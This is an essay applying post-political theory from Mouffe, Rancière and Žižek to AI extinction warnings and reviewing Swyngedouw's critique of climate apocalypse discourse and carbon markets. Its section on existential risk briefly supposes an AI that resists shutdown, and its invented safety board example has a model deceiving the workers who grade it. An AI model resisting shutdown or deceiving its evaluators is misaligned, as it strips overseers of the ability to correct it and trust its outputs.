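# Apocalyptic AI risk and the post-political condition

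## What post-political theory says, and the argument about AI built on it

Post-political theory is about societies in which expert management and broad agreement have replaced open conflict over how people should live together. Its best-known theorists are the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, the French philosopher Jacques Rancière and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek. They developed it mostly after the Cold War, and each had different reasons for rejecting the view, held by many commentators at the time, that liberal democracy and the market had won and only administration remained. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw later applied their ideas to climate change, arguing that warnings of a catastrophe for all humanity crowd out disputes about who causes the damage and who should pay.

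Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. If it threatens everyone, does it still matter politically who owns it, who makes decisions about it and who gains from it? Someone who takes the threat seriously may think that survival comes first and these questions can be left for later. A follower of Mouffe or Rancière would reply that companies and governments go on acquiring control over AI while the public discusses survival, and that any measure against the danger leaves some people with more power than others. A ban on the largest models, a licence for a few trusted firms and a state takeover of the laboratories might all lower the same risk, but they would put very different people in charge.

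None of this bears on whether the danger is real. A warning can quiet or start a political dispute whether or not it is true. Talk of extinction could suit certain companies and still be correct. Even if the danger is real, people could still want different things done about it.

### Existential risk from AI

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. If humanity lost control, people would survive, perhaps comfortably, but could no longer correct or replace the systems that run their affairs. People who worry about this risk describe several routes: a system more capable than its makers pursues a goal they did not intend and resists shutdown, a small group uses AI to build a weapon that nobody can contain, or institutions hand over so many decisions that they cannot take them back. An extinction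 warning is a public statement that presents AI as a threat to the survival of humanity as a whole, such as the one-sentence statement that AI researchers and company heads signed in May 2023. Warnings about lost jobs, surveillance or unfair decisions by software differ because they identify particular groups of people as the victims.

### Mouffe: the political, hegemony and agonism

Mouffe (2005), in *On the Political*, distinguishes "the political" from "politics". By the political she means "the dimension of antagonism which I take to be constitutive of human societies". Politics is the set of practices and institutions, such as elections, ministries and budgets, that create an order and organise life together in the presence of that antagonism. The political is the underlying fact that people want incompatible things and no neutral procedure can show who is right. Mouffe therefore argues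 that experts cannot settle a political question. They can describe the probable results of each course of action, but somebody still has to choose between conflicting alternatives.

Mouffe thinks conflict is permanent because of how groups form their identities. A group becomes a "we" only by distinguishing itself from a "they", which she calls its constitutive outside, a term Henry Staten drew from Jacques Derrida's philosophy. Most such pairs are harmless, but a pair turns antagonistic when one side comes to see the other as a threat to its identity or existence. Mouffe's example is the break-up of Yugoslavia, where from a certain moment any difference, religious, ethnic or economic, could serve as a front line. Since political groups need a "they", and any such relation may turn hostile, antagonism always remains possible, though this does not commit her to saying that groups are always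 close to war.

Much of this comes from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that the political consists in distinguishing friend from enemy, and whose support for Nazism makes him an awkward ally. Mouffe accepts his point that every consensus rests on an exclusion and uses it to criticize two kinds of liberal theory. Aggregative theorists treat politics like a market in which people bargain over their interests. Deliberative theorists, Jürgen Habermas above all, hope that free discussion can produce a rational moral consensus. Neither theory allows for conflict that remains after bargaining and discussion. Habermas objects that if clashes between ways of life run through every question of justice, theorists end up with Schmitt's politics and undermine the possibility of democracy. Mouffe responds by breaking with Schmitt over pluralism. He allowed no such conflict inside the state because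 he thought a democratic people had to be homogeneous, while she wants to include it in a form that the state can survive.

Mouffe's argument relies on the concept of hegemony, which she developed with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau. A hegemonic order is an arrangement of power that people have come to take for granted. It arose from acts that shut out other possibilities, and over time its practices became so established that people forgot things could have gone differently. Opponents can still challenge parts of it, though Mouffe says that in any society some practices have to stay settled while people fight over others. She does not discuss AI, but the concept readily applies to it. Private companies train most of the largest models on computers that they own or rent, and governments write rules afterwards. On Mouffe's account, this arrangement is the outcome of earlier decisions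 about research funding, property and competition, though many people take it as a fact about the technology. An opponent could propose public laboratories or common ownership instead.

Mouffe recommends agonism, a form of conflict between adversaries who know that no rational solution will reconcile them, but who accept each other's right to fight and think of themselves as members of one political association. In antagonism, by contrast, the two sides are enemies who share no common ground and regard each other's demands as illegitimate. Mouffe also distinguishes adversaries from competitors, who want to occupy the offices of power but leave the structure of power as it is. Her favourite illustration comes from the writer Elias Canetti, who described a parliamentary vote as a battle between two armies that have given up killing. The outvoted member admits defeat without concluding that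 the majority was wiser, and goes on believing in the cause.

Agonism does not include everyone. In an essay on agonistic democracy in Electra, those who reject the shared basis of pluralist democracy still count as enemies and are barred from the agonistic struggle. Somebody must therefore decide who has rejected that basis, and Mouffe's premises imply that this decision is also political.

Mouffe also predicts that when people have no legitimate channel for a conflict, it tends to come back in antagonistic form. People then speak of right and wrong instead of left and right, and because they won't negotiate with evil, they treat the opponent as an enemy to destroy. She names right-wing populism and terrorism as examples. She also connects low turnout with parties that no longer offer distinct camps to identify with, because people vote out of attachment as well as interest. This prediction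 is the most testable part of her theory and also the least secure. Cases where suppressed conflict came back cannot establish the rule by themselves. A test would have to include societies where consensus was strong and no such conflict followed, and it would have to separate the effect of consensus from other plausible causes, such as the decline of an industry.

### Rancière: police, dissensus and consensus

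Rancière uses the word "police" to mean the order that assigns people their places and determines whose speech counts. In *Disagreement*, his main work of political theory, he defines it in part as "an order of the visible and the sayable", a passage Shaw quotes in *Reading Ranciere's Disagreement Today*. Under such an order, some activities are visible and others go unnoticed, and listeners take one person's words for argument and another's for noise. Shaw finds police in this sense in courts, prisons, workplaces and classrooms, wherever some people give orders and others face penalties for disobeying.

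The police order organises the "distribution of the sensible", Rancière's name for the way a community divides up what its members can perceive, say, think and do. The French word for distribution, *partage*, means both sharing and dividing. Interviewed by Bowman and Stamp in *Against an ebbing tide* (2011), Rancière said that this distribution shifts all the time, and sometimes fast. In 1789, he pointed out, nobody could imagine that an assembly of the people's representatives would try the king of France and sentence him to death. He denied that the distribution works like a machine that holds people in place with illusions.

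Rancière also thinks that every such order depends on an equality that it denies. To obey a command, people must understand it and understand that they have to obey it. The person who commands therefore relies on those he treats as inferiors having an intelligence equal to his own. Shaw discusses Rancière's example of a superior who ends an instruction with "Do you comprehend?", which usually means that the listener's job is to obey, not to comprehend. But the listener can treat it as a real question and answer that they understand perfectly, including what the speaker is trying to do by asking it. The two are then arguing, and the speaker has lost the distinction the question was supposed to draw between those who comprehend and those who obey.

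Rancière uses the phrase "the part that has no part" for the people a social order depends on but does not count. Žižek gives several examples in *For a Leftist Appropriation of the European Legacy*. The common people of the Greek city had no fixed place in its government and demanded to be heard on an equal footing with the aristocracy. In 1789 the French third estate declared itself to be the nation. In Poland, Žižek judges, the Communist leadership lost as soon as it had to accept the Solidarity union as an equal partner. Besides asking for a share alongside other interests, these groups claimed to stand for the whole community against those who spoke only for a privilege.

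The criterion is hard for outsiders to apply. Žižek denies that the burakumin, a Japanese caste of outcasts, ever made such a claim, yet they founded a national movement for equality in 1922.

Dissensus is Rancière's name for a dispute in which people who do not count in the existing order act as equals and so change what others can see and hear. In the words of *Disagreement*, this kind of political activity produces "a discourse where once there was only place for noise". Steven Corcoran, who translated and introduced Rancière's *Dissensus* (2010), points to nineteenth-century workers and women who acted on constitutional rights they had on paper but not in practice. Such moments are often short and can begin almost anywhere. In Tutt's *Interview with Jacques Rancière*, Rancière mentions the plan to remove a small public garden in Turkey in 2013 and the price of fuel for the Yellow Vests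 in France, both of which grew into conflicts over what people hold in common. He claims that anything may become political, but that most things, most of the time, do not.

In "Ten Theses on Politics", an essay reprinted in *Dissensus*, Rancière uses "consensus" to mean the annulment of dissensus rather than ordinary agreement. Under consensus, no such dispute can arise because everybody supposedly has a place already. Corcoran's introduction describes two ways this happens. Governments and their advisers replace the people, as a political subject, with the population, a sum of categories that statisticians can measure. They also hand politics over to professionals and experts, who choose among the options that the facts seem to leave. Rancière's usual example is pension reform, which the French state presents as a calculation of revenue, spending and future projections. Street protesters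 turn it into a dispute about time, work and life, and in the interview with Bowman and Stamp, Rancière says it also raises the question of "who is capable of thinking the future?" That question is even more relevant to debate about the long-term dangers of AI.

One difficulty with this theory is what anyone could build with it. Olsen (2021) argues in *Rancière's Two Theses on Politics* that the ten theses reduce to two, which set the material inequality of all dominant institutions against an equality that is necessarily immaterial. He calls the resulting dualism disempowering. The objection has some force, because if every lasting institution belongs to the police order, people who win a dispute and found an institution have by definition left politics again. Rancière has a partial answer, which the safety board example below illustrates.

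### Žižek and the word "post-politics"

Žižek did the most to popularize the word "post-politics". In 1999 he attributed it to Rancière, who has denied ever using it. Žižek uses it to mean a regime in which parties no longer fight for rival visions of society. They are replaced by "a collaboration of enlightened technocrats" and liberal multiculturalists, who negotiate between interests until they reach a compromise that passes for universal agreement. His book *Violence*, quoted in First Things' *No Higher Cause*, defines the post-political more briefly as a politics that claims to leave the old ideological struggles behind and "focus on expert management and administration".

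He sets this beside four older ways of taming political conflict, which he takes over from Rancière and extends:

- In arch-politics a closed traditional community gives everyone a place, so that no gap remains in which a dispute could start.
- In para-politics conflict becomes a regulated competition between recognised parties for office.
- In meta-politics, the Marxist version, the real events happen in the economy, and political struggle is a shadow of them that will one day give way to the administration of things.
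- In ultra-politics conflict becomes a war between Us and Them with no common ground. Žižek puts Schmitt here.

He thinks the conflict survives in disguise under all four. Post-politics shuts it out altogether, which he calls foreclosure, a term from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. What people can no longer say politically then comes back as violence, above all as racism against immigrants. Mouffe makes a similar forecast, but her mechanism, a lack of legitimate channels, is easier to examine because a researcher can look for the channels. It is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish a foreclosed conflict from a disguised one.

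Stijn Oosterlynck and Swyngedouw studied a more everyday example, the dispute over aircraft noise around Brussels airport. The noise fell unevenly on different districts, which set residents' associations against one another. People argued a great deal, but no general challenge emerged to the just-in-time economy that was producing the extra flights, so the argument stayed within limits that nobody had put up for discussion.

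Extinction warnings could fall under more than one of Žižek's categories. A proposal that specialists should license powerful models looks post-political, while describing humanity as at war with a rival intelligence looks more like ultra-politics with a nonhuman enemy.

### Where Mouffe and Rancière part

Mouffe is concerned with whether opposed projects can compete, and Rancière with whether the uncounted can appear as equals. They differ most clearly in what they expect from institutions. Mouffe wants parties with a clear left and right, and a parliament where they confront each other. She recalls that when parliamentary politics collapsed in Germany, the Jews became an antagonistic "they". Rancière thinks the state constantly works to turn political scenes into matters of management. In the conversation with Tutt, he criticises Laclau and Mouffe's strategy of linking many separate demands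 into a "chain of equivalences". He thinks it replaces a political subject with a collection of small identity groups, gathers them behind a leader who gives them one voice, and accepts parliamentary logic.

They also disagree about what political conflict consists of. Mouffe starts from opposed groups, while Rancière starts from a count of the community's parts and treats the conflict as a dispute over that count. Corcoran insists that dissensus has nothing to do with a divide between friend and enemy. He is writing there against Schmitt and does not name Mouffe, who had herself given up Schmitt's version of that divide inside the state, so she is closer to Rancière than the remark might suggest. Žižek's scheme puts them further apart again, because he counts regulated agonism as para-politics, which would make Mouffe's remedy another way of keeping politics out.

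Rancière told Bowman and Stamp that France's National Front succeeded partly because it revived an idea of popular power that the managerial parties of left and right had dropped. Mouffe's explanation of the far right is similar, but Rancière's definitions can lead to a different conclusion. Shaw uses them to argue that a movement whose aim is inequality is a form of policing and cannot be political, so a surge of public anger may leave a society as depoliticized as before. Rancière himself is less strict, and says that political division also produces bad things.

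### An invented example: the AI Safety Board

Suppose a government sets up an AI Safety Board with five computer scientists and four representatives of the companies that train the largest models. Developers must apply to the board for a licence for any training run that would exceed a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of operations used in training. The members have agreed to tolerate a one in ten thousand chance that a model causes a catastrophe, and they vote on whether each application meets that standard. They are honest and competent. They argue about test methods, and they once refuse a licence to a company represented on the board.

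Mouffe would object that some options never come to a vote, though she would have no reason to object to scientists testing models. No board member stands for public ownership of the largest models, a permanent halt, or a veto by the employees whom new systems would replace. The members disagree about how to reach a shared aim, which is for the present companies to keep developing AI at an acceptable risk. The figure of one in ten thousand also reflects a choice, because a shareholder who expects to grow rich from the next model and a translator who expects to lose their living to it may reasonably accept different odds. On her principles, parties with opposed programmes should contest the board's mandate in elections and in parliament, and the losers should keep the right to campaign to reverse it. The scientists could then continue their tests under whichever mandate had won.

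In Rancière's vocabulary, the board is part of the police order, and so is any board that might replace it. Calling it police does not condemn it. When Bowman and Stamp asked whether police is always a bad thing, Rancière answered that, where the word means the running of institutions and the management of populations, "there is a good and a bad police". A board that prevents a disaster is better than one that lets it happen. This is also his partial answer to Olsen, since an institution can be worth having even though it is not politics.

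He would be interested in a group whose words the board has no way of receiving as judgements. Say that contract workers, who grade a model's answers for a few dollars an hour, notice that it deceives them in certain tasks. They submit a written report as a safety finding, and the board's secretariat files it under labour complaints. The workers then come to a public hearing, read their report aloud and question the company's scientists about it as fellow examiners. This is dissensus, because they dispute the board's line between technical evidence and workplace grievance, and act as people who can judge the danger before anyone has granted that they can. If the board responds by adding a tenth seat for a workers' delegate, the workers have gained something real, and the existing order resumes with one more place in it.

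A board would meet Mouffe's requirement much better than Rancière's if rival parties contested its mandate at every election but the graders still had no standing. The graders' hearing, by contrast, would count for Rancière even if no party took up their cause. Mouffe could fairly object that the same companies would still be running the same models a month later.

### The argument in five steps

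These concepts make it possible to state an argument about AI precisely enough to test. The argument extends post-political theory to a new subject and does not appear in the works by Mouffe, Rancière and Žižek discussed above.

1. The threat is shared. People who issue extinction warnings present AI as a danger to every human being.
2. The threatened subject is united. They treat humanity as one party with one overriding interest, survival, and the differences between owners, workers, users and states drop out of sight.
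3. The enemy is external. They locate the danger in the AI system, as something outside society, and so draw attention away from the people and institutions that build, finance and deploy it.
4. The remedy belongs to experts. What to do then looks like a technical problem, and the decision passes to those who understand the machines.
5. The conflict disappears. Disputes over who owns AI, who decides about it and who gains from it fade from public life, or return only as moral denunciation and extremism.

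Steps 1 to 4 are premises meant to support the conclusion, step 5. Each step supposedly tends to lead to the next but doesn't logically entail it, so a critic can accept the argument up to any step without accepting the rest.

The move from a shared threat to a united subject is doubtful, because people exposed to the same danger need not want the same response. Everyone may stand to die in the same disaster and still disagree about which risks are worth taking, who should bear the burden of caution and whom to trust with emergency powers. Mouffe gives a reason to be suspicious of a speaker who skips over these disagreements. Writing about plans for a cosmopolitan world order, she asks whether they could amount to more than the rule of a power that hides its dominance by "identifying its interests with those of humanity". This suspicion is only a starting point, because step 2 does not describe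 a speaker who says "everyone is at risk" and then names the companies responsible.

Her account of identity also suggests why step 3 might follow. A "we" needs a "they", and if the "we" includes every human being, the "they" can't be human, so a machine is the obvious candidate. An adversary, in her sense, is a fellow member of the association with a legitimate cause. A machine of this kind could hardly be that, so it would have to be an enemy. But those who warn about AI don't have to draw the line between humans and machines. If they draw it between the public and a handful of reckless developers, the "they" is human again, and the warning opens an ordinary political conflict.

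Step 4 rests mainly on Rancière's account of consensus, and it conflates authority to diagnose a risk with authority to decide what to do about it, which the invented board kept separate. Experts may be the only people able to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but that gives them no special standing to decide whether a private company should own such a model. To support the step, a critic has to show that authority over the decision actually passed to experts along with authority over the diagnosis.

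Step 5 is a claim about the effects of warnings, so their wording cannot establish it. The relevant evidence is whether parties, unions, courts and legislatures fought less over the ownership and control of AI once the warnings had spread. The clause about moral denunciation and extremism could also make the argument impossible to refute. If silence counts as erased conflict, and anger counts as that conflict returning, then no state of public life could count against the argument. It must therefore be open to refutation by some observations, and Mouffe's and Rancière's theories together supply two: parties campaigning on opposed programmes for AI, and people without recognised standing forcing their way into the decision as equals.

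Swyngedouw's writing on climate change comes closest to this argument. He combines the ideas of Mouffe, Rancière and Žižek in one account of climate discourse, which he divides into eight traits. Steps 2 and 3 have direct counterparts in this account. He argues that climate discourse turns "the people" into a single humanity facing an outside threat, although people differ greatly in their responsibility for warming and their means of coping with it. No published work appears to apply his account to AI trait by trait.

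## Swyngedouw's account of climate apocalypse

Swyngedouw, who works at the University of Manchester, studies how political power shapes the environment. His best-known work on climate apocalypse is *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), an article in the journal Theory, Culture & Society. By the late 2000s, films, summits and protests were keeping climate change high on the policy agenda, yet Mouffe, Rancière and Žižek were arguing that real political dispute had withered over the same years. Swyngedouw explains this by saying that climate change entered public life in a form that left out political conflict. He also thinks climate policy helped create the post-political condition, because it was one of the areas where governments learned to rule by expert management and consensus.

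In a 2009 conference draft, *Climate Change as Post-Political and Post-Democratic Populism*, Swyngedouw accepts "at face value" that Western democracies have become post-political and asks only how climate change contributed. His argument is therefore not independent evidence for the three theorists' diagnosis.

### The science and its staging

Swyngedouw accepts climate science. He writes in the draft that human activity, mainly the burning of fossil fuels, causes most of the build-up of greenhouse gases, and he dismisses as mavericks the few scientists who deny this. In *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change* (2013), a commentary that partly abridges his essay *Depoliticized Environments* (2011), he goes further and says that the catastrophe has already arrived for some people in some places and will get worse.

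Swyngedouw attacks the staging of climate change, meaning the images, victims, culprits and remedies that politicians, companies and campaigners choose when they present it. People who agree on every temperature record can still tell different stories about climate change. In one story, a gas endangers humanity. In another, oil companies and their customers have grown rich while a farmer in Bangladesh loses land to the sea. He thinks the first story has become standard, and he tries to explain how it keeps the second out of politics.

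### From fear to policy

The process starts with images of catastrophe, which together create a general fear of nature out of control. Swyngedouw lists scorched land, hurricanes, disintegrating icebergs and a world without water. He also includes Ebola, tsunamis and the end of cheap oil, which have less to do with carbon dioxide. The urban historian Mike Davis called this kind of fear "ecologies of fear". Swyngedouw cites a March 2009 speech in which Prince Charles warned that without action "the consequences for every person on this earth will be severe and unprecedented".

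Swyngedouw argues that this kind of fear displaces social conflict because everyone seems to face the same danger and need the same rescue. The most extreme figure he quotes is James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, who suggested in 2009 that Britain might need to suspend democracy to survive, as in wartime. Few climate campaigners asked for anything like that. Swyngedouw picks his examples to illustrate a pattern and does not measure how common they were or whether frightened audiences argue less about who should pay.

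Scientific facts then pass straight into policy. Swyngedouw describes this using the French sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between matters of fact, which researchers can establish, and matters of concern, which people care about and dispute. Suppose researchers find that emissions must halve by a certain year to keep warming below a certain limit. The finding does not establish whether this is the right limit, whether rich countries should make the first cuts, or whether a government should tax petrol or take over the power stations. A political argument should come between the fact and the policy, and Swyngedouw thinks the climate debate skips it by treating the facts as "not only necessary but sufficient". He calls this a short circuit. In *Anthropocenic Promises*, a set of lecture slides, he illustrates it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations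 body that reviews climate research, and the committee that awarded it a Nobel Peace Prize.

"Sufficient" is too strong. If the facts had been enough, governments would have cut emissions sharply, and Swyngedouw would have had no reason to call the 2009 Copenhagen and 2011 Durban climate conferences "utterly disappointing". The weaker claim that governments, when they do act, tend to present their chosen measure as the one the science requires holds up better. A critic can object to this practice and still accept all the scientific measurements.

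### Carbon dioxide as quilting point and fetish

A frightened public still needs something definite to act on, which in Swyngedouw's account is carbon dioxide. He calls the gas a "quilting point", a term from Lacan. Lacan thought that the meaning of words keeps shifting because each word depends on others, but that at certain points it becomes fixed for a while. He named these points after the upholstery buttons that hold a mattress's stuffing in place, as Kingston University's *Point* explains. The end of a sentence is one such point, since the last word can settle what the earlier ones meant.

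Once people think of a flood, a dying coral reef, a cheap flight and a gas boiler as matters of carbon dioxide, they become parts of one problem, which suggests one remedy, less of the gas. Without that link they have no obvious common meaning, and the flood may bring to mind bad planning and the flight a holiday. Swyngedouw also applies to carbon dioxide Lacan's term *objet petit a*, an object that sets desire in motion without being the thing desired. Hardly anyone cares about a concentration of carbon dioxide for its own sake. People want safety or a better world, and they attach their fears and hopes to the number. He mocks the search for the "right" climate by asking whether it might be the climate of 1989.

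Swyngedouw also calls carbon dioxide a fetish. One source of the word is Karl Marx, who used "commodity fetishism" for the way relations between people come to look like properties of things. A coat seems to have a price much as it has a weight, and the buyer doesn't see who sewed it or what they earned. Carbon dioxide can hide social relations in the same way. A tonne from village cooking stoves is chemically identical to a tonne from a private jet, and a uniform carbon price applies equally to both, although the villagers have far less choice than the passenger.

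The other source is psychoanalysis, where fetishism involves disavowal, in which a person knows something but behaves as if it were untrue. Officials may know that landowners, energy companies and trade rules help determine how much carbon dioxide a country emits, and still design policy as if the gas were the whole problem.

This part of Swyngedouw's account explains how attention can narrow, but he underrates the reasons for watching carbon dioxide. A socialist economy that burned the same amount of coal would warm the planet just as much, so the gas is not an arbitrary symbol. Counting emissions can also expose inequality, since measuring stoves and jets in the same unit shows how many stoves it takes to match one jet. Whether carbon dioxide works as a fetish depends on how people use the count.

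### The carbon market

Once carbon dioxide stands for the whole problem, governments can put a price on it and let people trade it. Swyngedouw's main example is the European Climate Exchange, where people traded futures and options on carbon allowances. An allowance in the European Union's trading scheme permits its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. A future is an agreement to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date, and an option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to do so.

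Futures trading on the exchange began on 22 April 2005 and passed one million tonnes in about a month, according to Global Custodian's *European Climate Exchange Sees Record Trading In Carbon Futures*. But Swyngedouw puts the volume of this trade at zero for 2005 and at 463 million tons for June 2009, and says the price of a ton ranged from less than 10 euros to more than 30. He sees this as commodity fetishism at its purest, because a gas with thousands of different social histories had become a uniform financial asset.

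The figure of 463 million is one month's trade. Climate Exchange's *Monthly trading update* (2009) lists 463,149 contracts for June, each covering 1,000 allowances or credits. Swyngedouw's 2013 commentary gives a newer figure of more than 3 billion tons by June 2010, but Mondo Visione's *ECX Monthly Report And EUA & CER Exchanges Volumes* (2010) shows that this total had built up since January. Comparing the two figures would therefore wrongly suggest a sixfold increase in a year. The exchange traded 585,296 contracts in June 2010, about 26 percent more than in June 2009.

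These trading volumes are a poor measure of the effect on the climate, since the same allowance can change hands many times before a power station uses it. They do support Swyngedouw's claim that a large financial market had grown up around carbon dioxide within a few years. Carbon pricing has spread a good deal since, to just over 29 percent of global emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). But the volumes cannot show that the market took climate policy out of political dispute. In June 2009, the US House of Representatives passed a bill for such a market by 219 votes to 212, according to the exchange's own report for that month.

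Swyngedouw could answer that the vote was about a policy instrument, and that nobody in the House was proposing to replace the economy that produces the emissions. In his view, people may still argue about technologies, the details of management and how fast to act, but not about the liberal-capitalist order itself. Everything has to change, as he puts it, "so that nothing really has to change". The residents near Brussels airport whom he studied with Oosterlynck argued within similar limits. The drawback of this defence is that it allows him to dismiss almost any dispute that doesn't challenge capitalism as a dispute over details.

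### "Apocalypse forever"

The title of the article comes from the German literary scholar Klaus Scherpe, who wrote of an "apocalypse forever" in place of "apocalypse now". In the Book of Revelation, the destruction of the world leads to salvation. Secular versions kept this pattern, and revolutionaries who expected capitalism to collapse also expected a better society to follow. Swyngedouw thinks that stories of environmental apocalypse no longer promise anything better after the end. In these stories, the end is always close but never comes, and the most people can hope for is that the present continues.

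The lecture slides quote a line from Prince Charles that fits this description: "We have 100 months left to act." Counted from March 2009, the period ran out in July 2017. Because he had set a deadline for action and had not predicted that the world would end on that date, nothing that happened in 2017 could prove him wrong. Part of what Swyngedouw takes for a peculiarity of the story comes from the physics, since the damage from warming increases gradually and does not arrive on a single day.

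In the 2009 draft, Swyngedouw claims that few people really believe in the apocalypse, and jokes that if academics did, they would not be sitting around writing obscure journal articles. This seems to conflict with his later statement that the catastrophe is already here. The two claims are consistent if people imagine a future catastrophe that strikes everybody, while the real one has already begun and strikes some people much harder than others. Swyngedouw complains that the imagined catastrophe distracts from the real one. He was still making this point in a 2025 lecture hosted by the European Center for Populism Studies, according to the center's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism*.

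Swyngedouw is less convincing about who benefits. In the draft, he describes apocalyptic images as a vital part of capitalism's present culture, which depends on managing fear. By 2013, however, he was reporting that political and business elites had pushed the climate aside after the 2008 financial crisis to restart growth. If they could drop the subject so quickly, they can hardly have needed this particular fear, though they may have replaced it with fear of economic collapse.

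### The eight populist traits

Swyngedouw then argues that mainstream climate discourse has the form of populism. He relies on Žižek, for whom populists imagine the people as one body and blame an intruder for troubles that their own society produces. Swyngedouw calls this pattern climate populism. He also cites the political scientist Cas Mudde, who defines populism as a conflict between a pure people and a corrupt elite, but much of what Swyngedouw describes would not fit that definition because it accuses no elite. *Illiberal Climate Populism* (2022) extends the charge of populism to many radical climate movements. Swyngedouw's 2010 article lists eight traits of climate populism.

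1. Everyone is a victim. Speakers present climate change as a threat to humanity as a whole, as Prince Charles did with "every person on this earth". People appear as sufferers from processes beyond their control, and hardly ever as political actors with different aims.

2. Humanity is homogeneous. Climate discourse does mention inequality, but uses it to strengthen the common alarm. Swyngedouw's example is the IPCC's finding that the poor will suffer first and most. He agrees with the finding. His objection is to the conclusion that the world must therefore deal with the climate in the name of the poor, which leaves aside why they are poor and what they themselves might demand.

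3. The enemy comes from outside. Carbon dioxide plays the part of the intruder, and removing the excess is supposed to restore a healthy system. Swyngedouw thinks the excess is a symptom of how the system normally works. He borrows the term "nature-washing" from the geographer Neil Smith, for people who admit that society has altered nature and then treat altered nature as the force that decides society's fate.

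4. Neutral experts guide the people. Populists say that the people know best, and in climate policy a supposedly impartial body of scientists and managers supplies what the people are to know. Governments add consultations in which companies, charities and citizens take part as "stakeholders". The participants can adjust a plan, but the economic order in which it has to work is not on the agenda.

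5. Nobody in particular is to bring about the change. Marxists looked to the working class and feminists to women, because these groups had both a grievance and a reason to fight. Climate discourse calls on all humanity to cooperate, and so has no place for a struggle in which one part of humanity wins something from another.

6. Demands go to the elites. Campaigners ask governments and companies to cut carbon dioxide, and do not try to replace the people in charge. Swyngedouw sees in this a "passive revolution", a term of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci for change from above that absorbs pressure from below. Leaders accept that there is a climate problem, and then offer markets and new technology as proof that capitalism can solve it.

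7. The politics has no proper name. "Socialism" and "liberalism" each name a kind of society that people can fight for or against. "Climate policy" and "sustainability" do not. In Rancière's terms, a name such as "proletariat" also made an uncounted group visible, and Swyngedouw finds no such group behind the word "climate".

8. There is no positive project. The demand to reduce carbon dioxide stays a single demand and does not grow into a picture of a different society. Problems then move around without being solved. Swyngedouw's example is nuclear power, which replaces an excess of carbon dioxide with uranium and radioactive waste and leaves the rest of the social order as it was.

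The traits overlap a good deal. The first, second and fifth all describe humanity as one body without internal conflict, and the last two both concern the failure to name a different future, so a speech that shows all eight may have only three or four separate features. A reader can check from a text whether the speaker addresses an elite or names a culprit, but needs a theory of capitalism to decide whether carbon dioxide is a symptom of how the economy normally works. The sixth trait fits a wide range of politics. Trade unions and civil rights movements have also put demands to those in power, and few people would call them apolitical for doing so.

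### What Swyngedouw proposes instead

Swyngedouw closes *Apocalypse Forever?* with a call to name the different environmental futures that people might want, and to accept conflict over them as part of democracy. On this view, someone who wants common ownership of energy should say so and expect opponents. He does not ask people to worry less about the climate. In the 2013 commentary he restates his call as a question of how to make decisions about nature political, whereas environmentalists have long asked how to bring nature into politics.

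Swyngedouw admits that action always closes the argument for a time. Whoever builds a dam or shuts a coal mine produces one environment and prevents others, and somebody loses. He calls this a "totalitarian moment" and regards it as unavoidable, since every government decision involves it. In his view, those who act should defend their choice as a political one and not claim that nature required it. His example is the eradication of HIV, which would destroy a part of nature and save a great many lives. The case for it rests on the value people place on those lives, and an appeal to preserve biodiversity would not settle the matter.

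The other half of Swyngedouw's proposal is equality. He takes from Rancière the premise that all people are equal as speaking beings, and he wants a fairer distribution of power over how societies remake their environments. The lecture slides refer to the protests in Taksim Square in Istanbul and in São Paulo as places where this kind of politics emerges, at a distance from the state.

Cutting emissions takes decades of steady investment, but Swyngedouw does not explain how long a decision may stay closed, who may reopen it, or how crowds in a square could keep a power grid running while it changes. He also does not describe the future he wants beyond calling it egalitarian, so his own proposal comes close to showing the seventh and eighth traits. He could reply that a theorist should not name the future for the people who have to fight over it. But a climate campaigner who asks for lower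 emissions now and leaves the shape of the low-carbon society to later elections could give much the same answer.

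## How well the account has fitted climate politics

If Swyngedouw is right about climate discourse, political and business leaders should broadly agree on the problem, disputes about it should stay muted, and governments should prefer market remedies. This fairly described much of the West in the 2000s, when he was developing the account. The preference for market remedies has lasted better than the other two features, since leaders in several countries have stopped agreeing and people have fought over climate policy in elections and on the streets.

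### The consensus of the 2000s

Politicians of rival parties took up the environment around the end of the Cold War, partly because they were looking for a new common purpose. Hammond (2021), in *Post-Political Communication and Sustainability*, quotes Margaret Thatcher telling the United Nations in 1989 that environmental damage was a new danger, appearing just as conventional political dangers receded. Three years later Al Gore, then a candidate for US vice president, wanted saving the environment to become the "central organizing principle" of the post-Cold War world. Newspapers gradually stopped treating climate science as a debate between equals. By 2006, according to Maxwell Boykoff's figures, which Hammond cites, only 3.3 percent of American coverage and 0.41 percent of British coverage balanced the two sides.

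Britain came closest to what Swyngedouw describes. In 2008 a Labour government passed the Climate Change Act, which set up an unelected advisory body, the Committee on Climate Change. Before the 2015 election the leaders of the three main parties signed a joint pledge to fight climate change whoever won. In June 2019 a Conservative government adopted the committee's proposal to cut emissions to net zero by 2050, and the target became law within weeks, although the Chancellor expected it to cost more than £1 trillion. Hammond complains that voters had no chance to choose or even debate the target.

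### Partisan division in the United States

American leaders agreed for a much shorter time. Leading Republicans and Democrats still accepted the implications of climate research in 2008, according to Jaffe (2018), a lawyer who had worked with environmental groups. Eight Republicans voted for the carbon market bill that passed the House in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The political scientist Theda Skocpol partly blamed the bill's main backer, the United States Climate Action Partnership coalition. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), she said the coalition had concentrated on deals in Congress and neglected its political base. It relied on friendly businesses to deliver Republican votes, which never came. Her own report, *Naming the Problem* (2013), also covers climate denial and the Tea Party, the conservative protest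 movement that emerged in 2009.

The coalition sought a deal among insiders on a market remedy, much as Swyngedouw's account would suggest. Its opponents mobilized voters and won.

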